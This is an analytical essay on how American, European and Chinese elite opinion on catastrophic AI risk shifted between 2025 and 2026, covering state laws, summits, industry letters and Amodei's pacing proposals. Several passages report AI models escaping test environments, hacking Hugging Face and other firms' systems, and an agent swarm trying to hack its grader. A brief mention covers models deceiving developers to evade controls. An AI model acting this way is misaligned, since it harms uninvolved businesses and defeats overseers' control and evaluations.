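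The weakest point of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the certainty in its title. Training might produce motives that are imperfect but tolerable, or researchers might catch problems in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a system too weak to escape are a poor guide to one that can, and that nobody would get a second attempt. Readers who reject their confidence could still think a smaller risk justifies action. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had supported SB 1047, recommended the book while remaining sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and several former national security officials also praised it.

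### A federal testing bill and a call for prohibition

On 29 September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress did not pass. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme, which would look for loss of control, deception of the developers and use by hostile actors. A company that released a model without taking part would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. A bad result would not by itself have blocked a release, but the department would have had a year to propose permanent rules, with nationalisation among the options if superintelligence seemed likely. The proposed programme was close to the classified testing that Beall had requested, and went well beyond the voluntary tests at the Commerce Department's renamed AI centre.

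The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". The demand was narrower than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but it had no fixed end.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed again. The new signatories included Bannon and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. Mike Mullen, the highest-ranking American military officer under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. So people who had spent their careers on rivalry between states were prepared to give up a weapon that many in Washington thought decisive. But the statement is about 30 words long and does not mention China, so it leaves open whether the signatories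 would want the United States to stop first.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which required nothing of them. Signing this one would have meant condemning their own companies' plans, so their absence does not prove they had stopped worrying.

### What California and New York require

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another California bill by Scott Wiener. The bill followed a report by the expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto. The report recommended more openness about risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

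The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also tell the state about serious incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and must not punish employees who report dangers.

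New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June. Its sponsors were Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, and an industry political committee later made Bores its first target. The version the legislature passed barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed this rule and brought the law close to California's.

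| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut down the model | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
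| Highest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a company for taking an unreasonable risk. The newer laws let it act against a company that hides its safety plan, misleads the public or breaks its own promises, but not against one that honestly publishes a weak plan. The fines are small for firms of this size, so much of the laws' effect depends on embarrassment and on lawyers and investors who read what the companies publish. Even so, both states now have laws specifically about catastrophic risk, which no American state had when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

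### The ban returns by executive order

Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill that autumn. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill was not the best place for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to trying to override state laws without offering a meaningful federal standard.

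Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December. In it he argued that heavy regulation could stifle the industry while it faced competition from China. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money, a penalty Cruz had also tried to use.

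An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so every existing state law stayed in force unless a court struck it down. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. He did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. The choice fits the evidence from June, when concerns about child safety turned some Republicans against the ban and concerns about catastrophic risk turned few if any. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order.

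### Old worriers and new recruits

Most of the people who spoke about loss of control in 2025 had been worried for some time, and the change for them was mainly that more people were listening. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licences for powerful AI models in September 2023. Beall had co-founded Gladstone AI, whose 2024 report for the State Department suggested making it illegal to train models above a certain size. Transformer took Senator Chris Murphy's June 2025 essay as a sign of change, but he had warned in March 2023 that "something is coming" and that the country was not ready. Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy* quotes ABC News as saying that Bannon had been one of the few voices on the right attacking unchecked AI "for years".

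The fight over the ban brought in new people. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* quotes the writer Jason Hausenloy, who thought the proposal had "awakened a new, populist coalition", and Thierer, who agreed and was dismayed. Paxton, Greene and most of the governors were part of this coalition. But they had joined a campaign for the right to regulate AI, and only some of them shared Beall's fears. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, and the harder question was what they did want.

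Mullen and Bernanke are probably newly concerned about catastrophe itself, since neither was known for warning about AI. Moran and Dunn may be too. Moran said he was still learning how the technology worked. Dunn asked about Anthropic's recent blackmail experiment, so he at least seems to have heard about new evidence. A few minutes of questions are not enough to tell whether either man would vote differently.

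Clear examples of leaders changing their position on AI risk in 2025 are hard to find. Newsom signed an AI safety bill after vetoing an earlier one, but the bill he signed required much less of companies, and he had already said in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe. Vance spoke more openly about the danger but did not change his policy. Almost everyone who pressed the issue in 2025 was a legislator, a state official, a campaigner or a former official. The people running federal AI policy continued to treat regulation as the more urgent threat.

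## Warnings and race arguments in 2026

In February 2026 the United States signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including China, the European Union and every member of the G7, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Federal AI policymakers were no more favourable to regulation than before, but the declaration contained little for them to object to.

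It dealt mainly with the wide adoption of AI and the benefits this could bring, and it referred to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. It presented safety mostly as a means to adoption, calling "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI the foundation for trust and economic gains. Brookings describes the summit, which admitted 300,000 people, as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the governments in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He offered them American chips, cloud services and models as a route to "strategic autonomy". That autonomy would be limited, because a country that runs its public services on American chips still depends on American export policy. But the offer was a change from Vance's warnings in Paris, and it followed from the aim of having the world run on American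 technology.

Brookings thought the signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. Trump's later decisions fit that reading. In 2026 he accepted a hotline with China and a voluntary accord with AI companies but rejected every proposal for binding international rules.

### A race that justified opposite policies

By the spring, a politician who said America must win the AI race revealed little about what policies they wanted. In April, Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* collected examples from that winter's hearings. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, spoke of an "arms race with China" while promoting a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Republican from coal-mining Kentucky, said the country was close to losing the race because China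 was building coal-fired power plants.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also said America had to lead. He was therefore "alarmed" that Trump was selling chips to China, and he wanted to restrict the sale of the most advanced ones. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, cited the arms race in support of a bill that would require certain chips to verify their location. The administration had defended its chip sales as a way to win the same race.

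Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used the story of a race "to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, was tired of the race language. He called the phrase "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it. Ted Cruz had warned a Senate hearing about ceding AI leadership to China as early as 2016, the year before Beijing published its AI plan.

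None of the politicians in the article mentioned loss of control. The political scientist Dan Cassino had not yet seen candidates campaigning hard on AI safety and expected voters to care more about what data centres did to their electricity bills. In a Quinnipiac University poll that March, 80 percent of respondents were concerned about AI and 70 percent expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

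The argument about China could still delay even a mild safety measure. In May, because of competition with China, Trump postponed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily share new models with the government before release. He signed it within two weeks. Since sharing was voluntary, a company that feared losing time to a Chinese rival could decline. The government set up a voluntary security review of advanced models in early August, but its terms were still unclear in mid-September, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

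### Warnings from inside the companies

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic and Google also reported that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests, and CNN reported in August that one of Meta's had done so. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the companies were now explaining why their own systems had attacked businesses that had nothing to do with the tests. That made loss of control harder to dismiss politically than it had been in 2023, when Marc Andreessen complained that people who feared AI offered no testable hypothesis.

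On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Asking for the means to slow down was a smaller request than the six-month halt that campaigners had demanded in a 2023 letter. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although the heads of the leading laboratories had not signed the 2023 letter. Sam Altman said the same month that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up.

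Jacob Coxon, 27, went further on 8 September and left the AI industry altogether. He had trained models at OpenAI for most of three years, then moved to Anthropic because it seemed more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He also said that AI developers sincerely thought their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

One former employee cannot speak for thousands of colleagues, and people who resign in protest are not typical. But the July letter supports a weaker version of Coxon's last claim, that many people inside the companies thought AI development might need to go more slowly than competition would allow.

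### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In January he had taken nearly the opposite view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), where he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. He also complained that when worry peaked in 2023–2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" and made a backlash inevitable.

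He had partly changed his position by June. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. His company had by then released Mythos, a model powerful enough that he expected serious biological and autonomy risks to follow soon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous systems.

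In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were increasingly able to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. By Amodei's account, the swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual agents for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading it. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

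He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thought that if slowing down gained even a year or two, researchers could use it to reduce the danger greatly. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, though it leaves out the time governments could have used since 2023 to write laws and build testing institutes.

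Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
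- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify.

He had not changed his view of China. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). He wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but accepted that a worldwide slowdown needed China's cooperation. He therefore had in mind a slowdown that preserved the American lead.

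Other companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", which was consistent with his signing the 2023 letter, although he had since founded an AI company.

OpenAI's position changed more. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, mentioned China in every request to the White House and asked for testing to stay "purely voluntary". A few days before Amodei's essay, Lehane wrote that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements, including common testing and independent assessment. He also wanted international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman, who had told senators in 2025 that prior government approval would be "disastrous", now wrote that "no amount of American competitive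 pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes both men.

Lehane and Altman held the same jobs in both years, so this is one of the clearest reversals on record. OpenAI had also been responsible for the most serious incident of the summer, so it had a commercial reason to sound careful as well as a safety reason to be careful. It did make one commitment that outsiders could check. It joined Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators and give them offices, access badges and company laptops.

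Other executives did not change their positions. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta had reportedly had its own incident. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. He has an obvious financial interest, because Nvidia sells chips that developers would presumably buy more slowly if they agreed to pace themselves. But companies that were already ahead also stood to gain from a coordinated slowdown. Amodei himself wrote that it would let them do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

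### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the call the next day. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". On social media he called AI's threat to human existence a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". He said he would not stifle AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

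In these remarks, Trump claimed that the danger is imaginary and that the United States has to stay ahead. The claim about the danger is a prediction, and he offered no evidence for it beyond who he disagreed with. Staying ahead would still matter if the danger were real, but he would then have to weigh it against the chance of a catastrophe, which he refused to do.

His administration was also less opposed to government control than he sounded. In the same post, Trump boasted of "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei. The Pentagon had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of Mythos, according to Roytburg. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that Trump said at the UN that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. He objected to general rules that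 would bind the government as well as the companies, but kept the power to act against a particular company when he chose.

Beijing objected to a different part of Amodei's essay. Asked about his call to restrain Chinese AI, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Castillo and Chan also report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks. Chinese officials therefore did not dispute that AI was dangerous, but they rejected the idea that a country could ask China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it permanently behind.

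That complaint has some force, because a government has little reason to sign an agreement under which it expects to lose the contest. It is also convenient for China, since an agreement that removed the chip controls would give it the computing power it lacks. China is more open than the United States to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures that September, neither China nor the United States joined them.

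France's position had changed since the Paris summit, when President Macron's envoy had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Still under Macron, France organised a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September about malicious uses of AI and the risk of losing control of advanced models. Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio were on the list of speakers.

In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argued that only Trump and his allies wanted AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. This was nearly true judging by governments' statements, but less so judging by what they were willing to sign. Trump also had the support of the head of the world's most important chip company and of one of the largest AI developers.

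### Two summits and a voluntary accord

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting incidents.

If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a prompt explanation through such a channel could stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. Events that summer had shown that something like this could happen. But a hotline helps only after an accident and doesn't slow the development that makes accidents more likely. Analysts told ABC News that the two countries shared the risk but remained competitors (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Within about a week, Trump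 was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's name came from Trump, who had begun to call AI "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

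Meta signed the accord, and Zuckerberg spoke in favour of its audits at the White House, although he had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. These positions are consistent, because a company can undergo an audit and still develop models as fast as it likes, as long as nobody has the power to hold a model back when the audit goes badly. Several of the same companies had already made voluntary safety promises in Seoul in 2024. The accord is better evidence that Trump felt some pressure to show concern than that he had changed his mind about speed.

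In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government put that into a written statement.

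If Bessent was right, the agreement covered much more than Joe Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It would also be much harder to apply, since armies use AI for tasks from scheduling repairs to choosing targets, and a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has technically taken part in the decision. Neither the September nor the November meeting committed either country to slowing AI development.

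### Amodei's plan for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

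His plan depends on China. Suppose American companies produce a much stronger model every six months, and a 90-day wait stretches this to nine, slowing them to two-thirds of their former pace. Chinese companies are eight months behind and do not slow down. They would gain four months a year and catch up after two years. In that time the Americans would have made what used to be 16 months of progress, so the slowdown would have given safety researchers eight extra months.

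Those eight months equal the original lead, and the result is the same at any other pace. A country that slows down alone cannot gain more time than its lead before its rival catches up. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but Castillo and Chan report that, by some measures, Chinese models were already as capable as American ones. Amodei therefore needs either chip controls to lengthen the lead or an agreement that makes both sides slow down, and chip controls make such an agreement harder to get.

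The calculation is probably somewhat too pessimistic. Engineers could keep working during the wait without the new model's help, so the American pace would fall by less than calculated. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might slow down too if those models came out less often.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Terry reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

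Andreessen and Vance had made the same charge before, and the plan's audits and export controls give it some support. But a compulsory wait after each much stronger model would most hold back whichever company has the strongest model, and Anthropic was among the leaders. Companies trying to catch up should welcome such a rule, yet Meta had opposed slowing down. Whether the law would protect incumbents depends on details that Amodei had only begun to outline, such as which developers it covers and who chooses the evaluators. Sacks's charge also leaves open whether the danger is real, and if it is, a self-interested proposal can still be sound.

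Legislation had stalled under a Republican Congress that followed Trump's lead. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

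## Fading attention, organised opposition or events: testing the explanations

Talk of an AI race spread through governments in 2024 and 2025, and warnings of catastrophe returned in 2026 with the same president in the White House. An explanation of the shift in elite opinion should fit both changes. Fading attention, a campaign against regulation, outside events and new officeholders each imply something different about whose views should have changed, and when.

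### Fading attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that society can solve the problem. In the third, they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. In the fourth, many lose interest because they feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem attracts attention. In the fifth, the original problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the cycle began, and the institutions founded during the alarm keep working.

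AI risk followed much of this path. ChatGPT prompted the alarm, and the fights over the EU's AI Act in 2023 and California's SB 1047 in 2024 showed who would bear the costs. The British and American testing institutes survived after the concern that led to their creation had faded, although both lost the word "safety" from their names. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that harm few people at any one time and that arise from arrangements benefiting many people or a powerful few. Both conditions hold for AI catastrophe, but human extinction does not meet his third condition, that the problem be too dull to hold an audience for long.

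Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles published on popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger.

The later decline is much harder to measure, because studies of the news cover different parts of the period. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They found three main debates about AI, one of which included whether to slow it down or speed it up. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, so it starts after the peak of concern. The studies also classify their material differently, so combining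 them would not give a reliable series from 2023 to 2026.

Catastrophe may never have dominated news coverage of AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies that found coverage to be generally positive and led by industry. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists writing about risks most emphasised social, economic and environmental ones. If so, talk of catastrophe had less room to decline in newspapers than in summit statements.

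Searches for "AI race" rose during the alarm about AI risk, not after it. Kraus reports that US Google searches for the phrase increased significantly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But many people were probably looking for news of a race between companies, since by early 2023 Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and Microsoft was investing $10 billion in OpenAI. The searches also come from the general public, so they are weak evidence about elites.

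Talk of risk can also shrink as a share of all talk about AI even as the amount of it grows. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI in one month, 30 of them about catastrophic risk. If it runs 400 in a month two years later, 60 of them about catastrophic risk, the number of risk articles has doubled while their share has fallen from 30% to 15%.

In the summit statements, mentions of "risk" fell in absolute terms, from 18 at Bletchley to one in Paris. Legislators, by contrast, paid increasing attention to AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators proposed 191 in 2023, and OpenAI counted 781 state bills in early 2025. The two state counts may define an AI bill differently, and many of the bills had nothing to do with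 catastrophe. Legislators may still have discussed catastrophic risk more often even as its share of the AI debate fell.

Downs was describing the public's interest, and the public did not lose interest in AI's dangers. Californians favoured SB 1047 by a wide margin in 2024, and 80 percent of Americans in a March 2026 poll were concerned about AI. Governments changed first, and sometimes abruptly. In November 2024 British ministers still expected to pass a law on powerful models within a year, but by the following February they had delayed it. Fading interest seldom changes policy that quickly. The revival of 2026 does not help test the theory, because Downs allowed for attention to return occasionally but did not require it to.

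### Organised opposition

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is a study of who promoted the race story. Liu, who based an article in Transformer largely on this study, follows the story from 2017 through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony and company submissions, and notes what each speaker wanted from the government.

Groups with different and sometimes opposing aims invoked an AI race with China. Defence contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI called for a larger Pentagon budget for AI to counter China, and the department's request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Investors and large technology companies wanted lighter regulation. People who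 expected AGI soon wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but an industry council representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stronger chip controls.

In 2021 the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, had similarly found that the story's loudest promoters came mostly from the industry and the American defence establishment. It also found that the story appealed to both political parties.

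Two of the four researchers have a possible conflict of interest. Hashim edits Transformer and Liu writes for it, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds work on AI safety. That gave them a reason to treat talk of a race as salesmanship. However, Liu also describes the funder's influence in Washington, including its support for RAND and for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. A more important limitation is that the researchers set out to trace the industry's use of the race story, so their work cannot show how much of it officials would have told without encouragement.

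The evidence of lobbying is strong, but evidence that it changed anyone's mind is much harder to find. The dates are also evidence against lobbying as the origin of race language. A campaign to defeat the AI safety movement would have had little reason to exist before the call for a pause in March 2023. By then, Congress's commission had already made most of the case for competing with China, and the Biden administration had restricted chip exports.

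Lobbyists seem mostly to have appealed to what officials already believed about China. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. This tactic would not work on officials indifferent to China.

The China argument also failed several times when the audience had other reasons to resist. An intelligence official dismissed Sam Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese project as a sales pitch. California's legislators passed SB 1047 despite a campaign claiming it would help China, and in 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that supporters had defended with the same argument. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological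 threat. The payments show how much the group wanted to persuade people, but not whether it succeeded.

France provides the best evidence of persuasion. Its government turned against binding rules for general-purpose models after intense lobbying by Mistral, without a change of president. But Mistral's rise had also changed the country's interests, so ministers might have reached the same position with less lobbying.

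Politics also influenced companies. In late 2024 Air Street Press observed that most technology companies had stressed political neutrality in 2022 and 2023, then rushed to present themselves as champions of American values as Trump's return became more likely. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their technology to military use. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million. These donations came after the election, so they are at least as good evidence that companies were adapting to the new government as that they had shaped its views.

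### Events

In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. John Kingdon had argued earlier that such events rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves. He thought they usually strengthen a concern people already have and matter most when somebody has a policy ready.

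| Event | Changes that came first | Changes that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's election, November 2024 | France opposed binding rules for powerful models; Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind; the China commission drafted its call for an AGI project | Britain delayed its AI bill; Trump revoked Biden's order |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | France planned a summit with little on safety; Biden said America must lead China in AI | Andreessen spoke of a "Sputnik moment"; two members of Congress proposed to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices |
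| Escapes from AI tests, disclosed from July 2026 | Amodei asked for government power to block dangerous systems | Employees asked for tools to slow development; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a slower pace |

An election affects policy through the people it puts in office and through what others expect from them. It is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because everyone knows the date in advance. Trump's election could affect Washington by changing who held office there. It could also affect British ministers as an outside event, because they kept their jobs but wanted to align with him.

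DeepSeek's breakthrough fits Kingdon's account better than the idea that an event created a new opinion. R1 gave a vivid example to people who already wanted to compete with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, saying "we want to win against China" at the Senate hearing in May 2025, but Democratic senators had already expressed worry about Chinese AI at hearings in 2023.

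Causes are also hard to separate because the events of early 2025 came so close together. Kraus describes how leading AI companies signed a pledge at the 2024 Munich Security Conference against the deceptive use of AI in elections. It expired at the end of the year, and nobody tried to replace it at the February 2025 conference. The president of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the discussion there had moved to AI's opportunities and Europe's fear of falling behind. The 2025 conference came less than three weeks after Nvidia's crash, four weeks after Trump's inauguration and days after the Paris summit. The pledge was also tied to a year of many elections, so the companies had less reason to renew it.

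The incidents of 2026 are a much cleaner test, because the American president stayed the same and the most important companies kept their leaders. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists the early reactions. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By 3 August, advocacy groups had asked for a federal investigation and Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Representatives Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, had jointly asked the company for a briefing. The paper also cites a report that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had escaped its test environment, which made it harder to treat the problem as one of which country owned the technology.

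But some of the renewed concern came before the incidents. Capelouto reports that by early May, Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. Critics attacked him with the AI race argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard. Amodei made his first proposal for blocking dangerous models in June.

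The same incidents left some people unmoved. Trump dismissed AI's threat to human existence as a hoax less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Kingdon's argument explains this fairly well. The incidents moved people who already took the danger seriously or were accountable for it, and gave others little reason to change their minds.

### New officeholders

The change of government in January 2025 can explain why the White House dropped its concern about safeguards, but not its aim of leading in AI, which predated the change. In his farewell address on 15 January, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Joe Biden warned that without safeguards AI "could spawn new threats" and insisted that America, "not China", must lead the world in developing it. Eight days later Trump signed an order to sustain American dominance that did not mention catastrophic risk.

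The change of president therefore explains much of the fall in official American talk about danger, but not much of the talk about competition. It also ended or weakened several international efforts. Kraus lists the Biden administration's UN resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported, its declaration on responsible military use, and its talks with Chinese officials in Geneva.

A change of officeholders cannot explain changes by people who kept their posts, and several did change:

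| Who | More cautious | Less cautious | More cautious again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2023: proposed licences for powerful AI | May 2025: called prior approval "disastrous" | September 2026: endorsed a slower pace |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023: warned Congress about biological risks | January 2026: called slowing down "fundamentally untenable" | September 2026: called for a slower pace |
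| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | | March 2025: wanted voluntary testing | September 2026: wanted mandatory requirements |
| French government under Macron | 2022: proposed rules for general-purpose models | November 2023: opposed binding rules for them | September 2026: organised a UN meeting on loss of control |
| Peter Kyle, British technology secretary | November 2024: expected to legislate within a year | 2025: delayed the bill | |
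| Jared Polis, governor of Colorado | 2024: signed a major AI law | 2025: supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws | |

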